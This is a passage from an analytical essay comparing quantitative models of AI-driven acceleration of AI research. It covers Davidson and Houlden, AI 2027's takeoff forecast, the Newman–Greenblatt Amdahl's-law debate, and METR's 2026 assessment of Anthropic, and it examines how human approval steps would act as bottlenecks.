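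They define r as λω/β and write p for λω. The ratio between successive doubling times is then 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which is the toy model's ratio when p is 1. With a smaller p, the pace changes more gradually. The median values are 0.5 for ω, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so p is 0.3 and r is 1.2. With these values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last.

The simulations draw four numbers at random from these ranges.

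| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for the initial speedup draws on several rough estimates. The five interviews suggest that software progress would become about 10 times faster, or 28 times if the separate gains that the researchers expected are combined. Davidson and Houlden's equations give 15, because having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times and having each of them think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5 times. Adding researchers helps less than making them think faster because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden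 chose a median of only 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits of software by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10^28 calculations, about 10,000 times their figure for a human lifetime of learning. They then estimate how much more efficiently an AI could learn than people do, since people learn from limited data and spend much of their time on things irrelevant to AI research. These estimates involve a lot of guesswork, and Davidson and Houlden consider the distance to the limits especially uncertain. In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit.

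The results are in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has provided about half of that progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

| AI progress achieved | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

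Davidson and Houlden say at most one significant figure in their results deserves attention. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major new approach to AI or enormous improvements in efficiency. They also estimate, very roughly, a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

In a run with every input at its median, software is assumed to have recently doubled every three months, and an eightfold speedup shortens this to about 11 days. After eight doublings, r has fallen below 1 and the doubling time reaches its minimum of just under 10 days. In the first year software doubles about 26 times instead of four, which equals 6.5 years of software progress at the earlier rate, or a little over three years of AI progress. The speedup peaks at about ninefold, so nearly all of the gain comes from the initial eightfold jump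 and very little from the feedback loop.

### What if labour cannot replace computing power?

The run depends on σ being 1. If σ is lower, each 1% increase in labour raises research input by less as labour becomes abundant. To test this, we can keep the median values for λ and β and give labour and computing power equal weight before automation. When AI then supplies 900 times the original labour, 1% more labour raises research input by 0.5% if σ is 1, but by only 0.2% if σ is 0.83, the lower end of the range that Forethought considers most likely. With σ at 0.83, the initial r is 0.49 instead of 1.2. It is above 1 only if σ is above about 0.95.

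If the initial speedup is still 8, software doubles about half as many times in the first year when σ is 0.83 as when σ is 1. That is still about a year and a half of AI progress, with no growth in computing power. σ affects whether progress accelerates far more than it affects whether the first year is unusually fast.

The result would also change if better software reduced the computing power that experiments need. If that requirement halved whenever software doubled, effective labour and effective computing power would double together. σ would then not affect whether progress accelerated, and r would be λ/β, or 2.4 at the median values. Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether useful experiments would need less computing power as software improved.

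Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations on their model. In one, companies have to train new models from scratch, and training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year hardly changes. Some of the efficiency gains go toward shortening training runs while progress speeds up, but companies can lengthen the runs again as progress slows, which softens the slowdown.

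In the other variation, AI's contribution builds up over five years, starting with a 10% boost to the pace of software progress. The chance of at least ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, which Davidson and Houlden attribute to more favourable assumptions about r and the limits of software. This variation includes the period when people still do part of the research, but represents it only through the size of AI's boost. It does not model human tasks separately, so it cannot show what would happen if people had to keep doing one of them.

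### Two different measures of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three AI fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared improvements in software efficiency with the number of published papers, their proxy for research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

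These figures measure something different from Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, so they don't directly support it. Ho and Whitfill define r as λ/β, the returns when labour and computing power grow together. Davidson and Houlden multiply λ/β by labour's weight, ω, to get the returns when only labour grows. If σ is 1, that product determines whether progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips.

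Ho and Whitfill estimate labour's weight from its share of research spending, because in a competitive market an input's share of spending should match its contribution to output. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing power, so labour's weight is about one third. With that weight, estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows. A σ below 1 would further weaken the argument for an explosion.

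Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method that avoids counting papers. Since late 2022, OpenAI's computing power has grown by about 1.3 a year on a logarithmic scale, and its staff by about 0.85. Weighting the two by their shares of spending gives growth of about 1.15 in total research input. They put the growth of software efficiency at about 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, which is below 1 even before the reduction for fixed computing power.

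Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate much like those from the paper counts, a figure of 1.4 that Epoch AI had published for computer vision. They made several adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More capable AI is worth more than extra copies of the old AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
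| No larger scales of hardware on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements used up before full automation | 1.2 |

The fixed supply of computing power reduces Forethought's estimate of r by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If Forethought had reduced it by two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do, and kept the other adjustments the same, the final figure would be about 0.5. But Ho and Whitfill don't include the first two adjustments, which together almost triple r. Both pairs of researchers start from similar historical data, so they disagree mostly about the value of more capable AI and the importance of experiments.

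The historical data also have problems. The number of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which are used in today's language models and owe much to work on computer vision. The figures for OpenAI leave out academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including academic research would lower the growth of research input and raise r. Ho and Whitfill had only average growth rates, so they also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate.

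How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues take the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and leave out any bottleneck from computing power. Each doubling of software then takes 24% less time than the last, compared with 3% less in Davidson and Houlden's model. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. The values of r are fairly close, at 1.4 for Chan and colleagues and 1.2 for Davidson and Houlden. The difference in speed comes mainly from λ, which is 1.40 in the first calculation and 0.6 in the second. For the same r, a higher λ makes progress accelerate faster because extra research effort raises the pace by more. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence on the value of λ.

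### Which models have room for a compulsory human step?

The models differ as much in what they leave out as in their results. In the table, σ refers to labour and computing power unless otherwise noted.

| Model | Where people appear | Computing power | σ | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 framework and GATE | They do the tasks that AI cannot yet do | Grows | 0.61 between tasks in GATE | Tasks left to people hold back output |
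| Trammell | No separate human step | One of the research inputs | 0 between research input and parallelization technology | An explosion also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves |
| Forethought's feedback loop | Nowhere | Fixed | No value chosen, but r is lower because hardware is fixed | r is probably between 0.5 and 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Nowhere | Fixed | 1 | 57% chance of at least 3 years' progress in a year, 18% chance of at least 10 |
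| Ho and Whitfill | In the historical data only | Grows in the data, fixed in the explosion | 1 in the baseline | r is 1.2 to 1.9 from counts of papers, but below 1 with fixed computing power |

The gradual models could represent some compulsory human steps with little change. A modeller would only have to cap the automated share at, say, 99%, as in the earlier extension of Tadepalli's equations. This cap would suit a rule that people must review one experiment in every hundred, but not a rule that a board must have five days to consider each new model, because the second rule adds waiting time rather than labour.

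Trammell's model fits waiting time better. A rule that made researchers wait would slow the growth of P, the amount of research that can usefully go on at once. If the rule stopped P from growing, the growth rate of AI technology would eventually fall. A modeller would still have to work out how a particular rule affected P, because a company could respond to a five-day wait by doing more work between approvals.

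Davidson and Houlden's model would need an extra term to represent a five-day wait for approval. The model adds up the time each doubling of software takes, so a modeller could add a fixed delay to every doubling. The modeller would have to decide how many approvals each doubling requires, because the model has no research cycles and software can double without anyone training a new model that needs approval. Forethought's toy model would need the same addition. Changing r would not represent the wait, because r describes how hard further improvements are to find, and the wait is five days however easy the next improvement is.

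## How does AI 2027 justify speedups of hundreds or thousands?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and has superintelligence by December 2027. By the end of the scenario, research goes 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, whereas Davidson and Houlden's median run peaked at about nine times the normal pace of software progress. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* points out that a 2,500-fold speedup means a decade of progress every day or so.

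Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains the reasoning behind this pace. It assumes that AI takes over coding in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow after that.

### Four milestones and a century of work

The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these coders as it has researchers, and each finishes tasks 30 times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job, including the choice of experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median one, measured on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive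 task.

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people would need to cross it alone, with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. They then estimate the AI research progress multiplier at each milestone. A multiplier of 5 means one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without any post-2024 AI.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Time with AI |
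|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

These figures are medians. The 80% interval is 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate and 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, and the 4-year estimate applies only if it isn't.

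### How 19 years become less than four months

Take the gap between the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent one. If the multiplier stayed at 25 throughout, 19 years of human work would take 19/25 years, or about nine months. If it were 250 from the start, the work would take four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it rise exponentially from one value to the other. If x is the fraction of the work already done, the multiplier is 25 × 10^x, and the time needed is

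(19/25) × ∫ 10^(−x) dx = 0.76 × 0.39 = 0.30 years

with x running from 0 to 1. The first half of the work takes 82 days and the second half takes 26.

The 19 years come from an estimate of how fast research gets harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI as good as the company's median researcher arrives after about 10 years' worth of research, and that people alone would then need 5 more years to build a superhuman AI researcher. Cumulative research therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so cumulative research must grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, or 2.25. That takes the total from 15 years to nearly 34, which is 19 more. If the first step took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19, and the interval with AI would last about eleven months instead of three and a half.

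These figures also imply high returns to research effort. A 50% increase in cumulative research (0.58 doublings) raises the progress multiplier about fivefold (2.3 doublings), so r, the number of doublings of the multiplier per doubling of research, is about 4. Davidson and Houlden's median r is 1.2, although they count doublings of software efficiency, not of the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that efficiency measures miss much of what research achieves. Efficiency can be measured by how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old model, but an old method might never match a new model with any amount of computing power. Davidson and Houlden double their r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that too little.

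Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates of the first gap, and three of them also estimated the second. Their combined medians were 0.55 years for the first and 1 year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the main forecast.

### Where the multipliers come from

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding goes about 100 times faster, while people still think, discuss results and wait for experiments at about the same speed as before. If coding took half of the cycle, Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of about 2. They estimate 5 because a company could change how it does research if code took almost no time to write. It could give its most urgent project all the chips for a while, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. They guess that this alone would make research 1.5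 to 3 times faster. The company could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruin a run, and test more variables at once. Multiplying the guesses, with a small deduction because copies of one AI system share blind spots, gives 5.8, and they settle on 5. As in the earlier models, coding substitutes for computing power, but here the effect of each kind of substitution is guessed separately.

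The same method gives a speedup of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reject that figure because it feels too high. Their rejection should also reduce confidence in the estimate of 5. For the researcher, they instead use surveys in two ways.

In one calculation, every researcher works 30 times as fast and so has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland had two informal polls, one of 185 people on Twitter and one of six AI safety researchers, about how research speed depends on computing power. From these they guess that a researcher with a thirtieth of the usual computing power would work at 22% of the usual pace, which reduces the speedup from 30 to about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the lack of variety among copies,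 which gives a total speedup of about 26.

The other calculation starts from the five interviews of March 2024, in which researchers imagined having 900 times as much labour. On average, they estimated a speedup of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to get the speedup of software progress alone, then multiply by the same 2.5 for quality, which gives 24. They were surprised that the two results were so close, but the results are only partly independent because both include the factor of 2.5.

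That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the later multipliers depend on the survey even more. The friends' median answer was a speedup of 6.25 from replacing median researchers with the best ones, and 3.25 from better judgement about experiments alone. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. Squaring 3.25 gives a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier to 250. The same reasoning would add another factor of 18 for superintelligence, but AI 2027 reduces this to 8 to account for expected diminishing returns, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

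The last eightyfold increase, from 25 to 2,000, is based on eight people's opinions about how much their colleagues differ, extrapolated well beyond the best of those colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the extrapolation is reasonable because differences between researchers show no sign of levelling off near the top. But a large gap between the median and the best researchers doesn't show how far the best are from the limit, and one of the researchers interviewed in 2024 doubted that much improvement beyond them was possible.

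The simulations also use a fixed value for each multiplier, so the wide intervals in the forecast come entirely from uncertainty about the human-only times. Yet Kokotajlo and Lifland's first survey-based estimate of the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier has a 90% interval of 8 to 139. If that multiplier were 8 and the next one 80, the 19 years of work would take about eleven months.

### How small the human share would have to be

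Under Amdahl's law, a speedup of S is possible only if the serial share is at most 1/S.

| Multiplier | Largest serial share | Longest serial part of a 100-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20 days |
| 25 | 4% | 4 days |
| 250 | 0.4% | 9.6 hours |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1.2 hours |

Even these shares are too high, because they assume that everything else takes no time. If the other steps ran 30 times as fast, as the milestones require, a 25-fold speedup would allow a serial share of only 0.7%, or about 17 hours in a 100-day cycle. A 250-fold speedup would be impossible at any serial share, unless extra copies of the AI could divide the steps among themselves and shorten them further.

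But the table applies to the number of cycles, while the multipliers measure progress. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's derivation, the whole increase from 25 to 2,000 comes from better research judgement. If cycles never ran more than 25 times as fast as before, the serial share could stay at 4% up to the last milestone. Each cycle would then have to produce 80 times as much progress as one run by a superhuman AI researcher, which already chooses experiments as well as the best person. The forecast could therefore be right even with a serial share far above 0.05%, but only if judgement can improve that much.

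### Newman's objection

Soon after the scenario came out, Steve Newman disputed these numbers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, arguing that a speedup of thousands requires nearly every detail of AI research to get faster. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, people collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs, check a model's safety and try it out informally. New kinds of models may need experts in law or business to produce data and judge outputs. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. In Newman's experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers want a speedup of just two.

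Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected this kind of objection. They imagined an AI system that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. Amdahl's law would then limit the speedup to a factor of 2. But if the AI also chose experiments that were each worth three times as much, research would progress up to six times as fast.

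The example is sound as far as it goes, but Newman answered that progress isn't simply the product of how well each activity goes. For example, if nobody can tell whether a model has become better at some subjective task, choosing superb experiments on other subjects won't fix that. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, and he expected AI to acquire it long after it could carry experiments out. The skill that is supposed to make up for the bottlenecks would then be missing during the years when they were worst.

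Lifland expected a shorter delay. A machine can check whether code works, which makes coding seem easy to automate, but a coding project that takes a person months has few intermediate results it can check. If AI learns to do such projects anyway, it may learn research judgement soon after.

### The weakest necessary skill

In the comments, Newman illustrated his objection with a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

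A commenter replied that even if AI systems were only as good as people at the last ten activities, they could still do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit to 3,000. Newman agreed that this works where speed is what matters. But he had in mind activities at which AI is incompetent, and many fast, incompetent workers may be no use.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt then pointed out that the milestones rule out this kind of incompetence. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job better than the best people, so it must at least match them at every necessary skill. If research depended on evaluating a model's writing, a system that couldn't do that wouldn't qualify. One of the forecast's authors thought this slightly too strict, because the system could be a little worse than people at a few activities. If it were worse at many, or much worse at any, it couldn't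 do the whole job 30 times as fast.

Newman accepted the point in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and had assumed that other people did much of the work of building a model.

The concession moves the disagreement to an earlier stage. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, a company may need much longer to build one, and the best AI help it will have is a superhuman coder. Newman said he might now raise his estimates of the time needed to reach the milestones. If people without AI would take 12 years instead of 4 to get from the coder to the researcher, the interval with AI would grow from about five months to fourteen. Greenblatt's reply also doesn't defend the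 multiplier of 5 in that interval, because a superhuman coder has to match people only at coding. People still choose the experiments and can still be the bottleneck.

Newman also remained doubtful about the size of the later multipliers. He argued that even minor delays would prevent a speedup of 2,000, and that supplies of chips, real-world data and human experts would grow little in so short a time. Commenters replied with two thought experiments.

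In one thought experiment, there are a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics would presumably advance more than 1,000 times as fast, even though it too involves many kinds of work. So variety alone can't limit the speedup when the workers can do every part of the job. For AI research, the limit would have to come from experiments. This seems right, and it means the later multipliers depend on the question about computing power that Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

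The other thought experiment imagines an AI company with the same chips as OpenAI but only 300 employees, all of ordinary ability and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal. It would surely make much slower progress. The argument is that if worse and slower researchers can cause a huge slowdown, better and faster ones should be able to cause a huge speedup. But slowdowns and speedups aren't symmetrical in Amdahl's formula. Making half of a process 100 times slower makes the whole take about 50 times as long, while making that half 100 times faster makes the whole take about half as long. The thought experiment is therefore weak evidence for large speedups.

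### Steps that a rule reserves for people

Greenblatt's reply settles the argument about steps that AI cannot do, because by definition none that matter remain after the second milestone. But the milestones are defined by what an AI system can do, and a company may not let it do everything it can. OpenBrain could have a superhuman AI researcher and still require a director to approve each training run. The approval would take just as long even if the AI were better than the director at judging the run.

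The multiplier of 25 therefore applies to an AI system in a company that lets it work without waiting for people. A company that required human approval would have a lower multiplier with the same system. The progress lost to a given delay also grows as AI improves. If a rule stopped all research for five days when the multiplier was 5, the company would lose 25 days of progress at the human pace. At a multiplier of 250, it would lose nearly three and a half years.

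Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument about judgement still has some force here. A company allowed only 20 training runs a year can use better judgement to get more out of each one. But it can't use the AI's judgement for this if the rule lets only people choose the experiments.

### The later model

In December 2025 the group published a new model to replace this forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calculates the effect of AI on research from coding labour, experiment compute and research judgement, which the group calls research taste. The earlier forecast had largely combined these into one guess.

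Coding consists of many tasks, which AI takes over one by one. The σ between these tasks is 1/3, so the tasks that people still do limit total coding labour. Suppose AI does 90% of the coding tasks in unlimited quantity, and all the human coders move to the other 10%. By the formula from Tadepalli's model, total coding labour can rise at most 32-fold. The model then takes roughly the square root of that, because coders working in parallel get in one another's way, and the gain falls to 5.6-fold.

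Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company gets through. If C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both after allowing for diminishing returns, the throughput X is

X = [w C^ρ + (1 − w) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on compute and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ. The model's median value for ρ is −0.155, which makes σ about 0.866, within Forethought's preferred range of 0.83 to 1. The table shows how throughput would respond to more coding labour at three values of σ, with experiment compute held fixed. For simplicity, it weights the two inputs equally, unlike the model.

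| σ between coding labour and experiment compute | Throughput when AI does 90% of coding tasks | Throughput with unlimited coding labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 0.866 | 2.2 times | 88 times |
| 1 | 2.4 times | No limit |

σ makes little difference while people still do a tenth of the coding, but it matters a great deal after full automation. The group's 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times normal. At the unfavourable end, going from full automation of coding to superintelligence can take more than six and a half years.

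Research judgement enters the model in a different way. It multiplies throughput, so a company whose experiments are twice as well chosen advances twice as fast, however scarce its chips are. This puts Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer to the Amdahl objection into an equation. With J for judgement and A for the efficiency of software, as before, the growth rate of A is proportional to

J × X × A^(−β)

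If training compute is fixed, the AI's judgement improves in proportion to A^m. If throughput, X, is also fixed, growth accelerates whenever m is greater than β, meaning that judgement improves faster than research gets harder. σ isn't part of this condition because it affects only X, and if σ is below 1, more coding labour eventually stops raising X. An intelligence explosion in this model therefore depends mainly on how fast AI's judgement improves. The group estimates this rate from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures, since nobody has a long record of AI choosing experiments.

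The condition fails with median settings. If judgement were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the previous one, whereas in the *AI 2027* forecast each doubling takes about 30% less time than the previous one. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Progress in the full model is faster than this comparison suggests, because computing power also grows and better coding helps a little.

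The equations include people only as coders and researchers whom AI replaces when it outperforms them. The group does not analyse rules that would keep people in those roles. If people had to choose every experiment, J would stay at the human level and m would be zero, so the feedback from judgement would disappear however good the AI's judgement became. A five-day wait for approval would need an extra term in the equations, as in Davidson and Houlden's model.

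### How the forecasts changed

With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The comparable version of the old model predicted January 2027. About two of the five years' difference come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model did not account for the growing difficulty of research at this stage, and a calculation error also exaggerated the help from early AI systems. Including experiment compute, which the old model left out, adds about a year. Slower growth in chips and staff adds another, and smaller changes account for the rest.

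The forecast for the period after that milestone also became longer. The new model gives a 38% chance that AI gets from superhuman coder to superintelligence within about a year, the old median. For the closely related interval from full automation of coding to superintelligence, it gives a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. Lifland's estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. He thinks the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware production and the possibility that companies with abundant labour would move to research that needs fewer chips, both of which would speed up research.

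In January 2026 the group corrected an error in its comparison of the two models. The correction moved the new model's dates for a superhuman coder slightly later and made progress after that point a little slower.

The model has since become harder to update because it extrapolates METR's time horizons to predict when coding will be automated, and the best AI systems have now reached the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. In December, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up on such measurements by 2027. He said he would rather extrapolate from studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, if someone had done a good one every six months for the past few years.

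## What do measurements at AI companies show about human bottlenecks?

The forecasts so far took their figures for AI's effect on research from surveys and guesses. In 2026 Anthropic let METR use its internal data to look for a better estimate. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and thought the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

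### Twice the earlier pace

The estimate relies mainly on benchmark scores. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's illustration that the company seems to have progressed as far in the past year as in the previous two.

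The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR's possible explanations for that lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

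The measured speedup also depends on the chosen starting date. Anthropic's own data when it released Mythos Preview in April showed scores growing 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. This is consistent with Anthropic's September index, in which Claude led 26% of the research work under supervision and did none without people.

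METR also looked for obstacles to progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data. It is not confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived. The list leaves out human review and decisions, so the finding is better evidence against a shortage of computing power than against a shortage of people's time.

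### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the full version was about 100 pages long. METR had seen unreleased models' scores, staff numbers, records of which employees had contributed to which advances, and spending on AI agents. It had also interviewed about 15 people.

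The public version omits much of what would help locate a human bottleneck. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the things METR saw but could not describe. The public version also gives no figures for separate stages of model training, so outsiders cannot tell which stages became faster and which now hold up the others.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details about what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

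METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. The public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like, and the team members disagreed among themselves about the evidence.

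Anthropic had published a lower estimate three months earlier. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

This is closer to METR's estimate than it looks, because the two use different baselines. METR compares the present pace with an earlier one. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to 1.2, so research is about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2) as it would be without AI.

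METR, which had read both the public August report and a private version, nevertheless concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

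Later estimates from Anthropic were higher. The document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times, according to thezvi. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher still because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

### A serial share from two numbers

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect on their own work. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

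If each person's work really goes 12 times as fast and the company advances only twice as fast, something else must be holding it back. Amdahl's formula can estimate how much. Solving it for the serial share gives

h = (a/S − 1) / (a − 1)

When a is 12 and S is 2, h is 5/11, or about 45%. In a cycle that originally took 100 days, the slow steps would have taken 45. AI would have cut the other 55 days to about four and a half, leaving a cycle of about 50 days.

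The limit on the speedup would then be 2.2. Doubling everyone's uplift again, from 12 to 24, would raise the company's speedup only from 2 to 2.1. Anthropic would already have most of the speedup it could get from AI, unless the slow steps got shorter.

That conclusion depends on two uncertain inputs. The table varies them one at a time.

| Assumption | Speedup S | Uplift a | Implied serial share | Limit |
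|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures taken at face value | 2 | 12 | 45% | 2.2 |
| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 1.67 | 12 | 56% | 1.8 |
| Progress is at the low end of METR's range | 1.3 | 12 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Progress is at the high end of METR's range | 3 | 12 | 27% | 3.7 |
| Staff are really 3 times as productive | 2 | 3 | 25% | 4 |
| Staff are really twice as productive | 2 | 2 | 0% | None |

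So the same measurements could mean that Anthropic has nearly reached its limit, or that it has no such limit at all.

### Why 45% is only an illustration

The figure of 12 is the weaker of the two inputs. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering them and because one person's uplift is not the same as a speedup of the whole company.

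METR had already objected to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of their work, rather than its speed or quantity, and found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Featured Research* warns that even these estimates may be too high.

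The difference between value and quantity could produce an apparent bottleneck where none exists. Suppose a researcher used to run one analysis a day and now runs 12. The extra 11, which she would once have skipped, are together worth as much as the first. She may call herself 12 times as productive, but her work is worth only twice as much. If everyone at the company were like her and nobody had to wait for anything, research would go twice as fast, and Amdahl's formula would still give a serial share of 45%.

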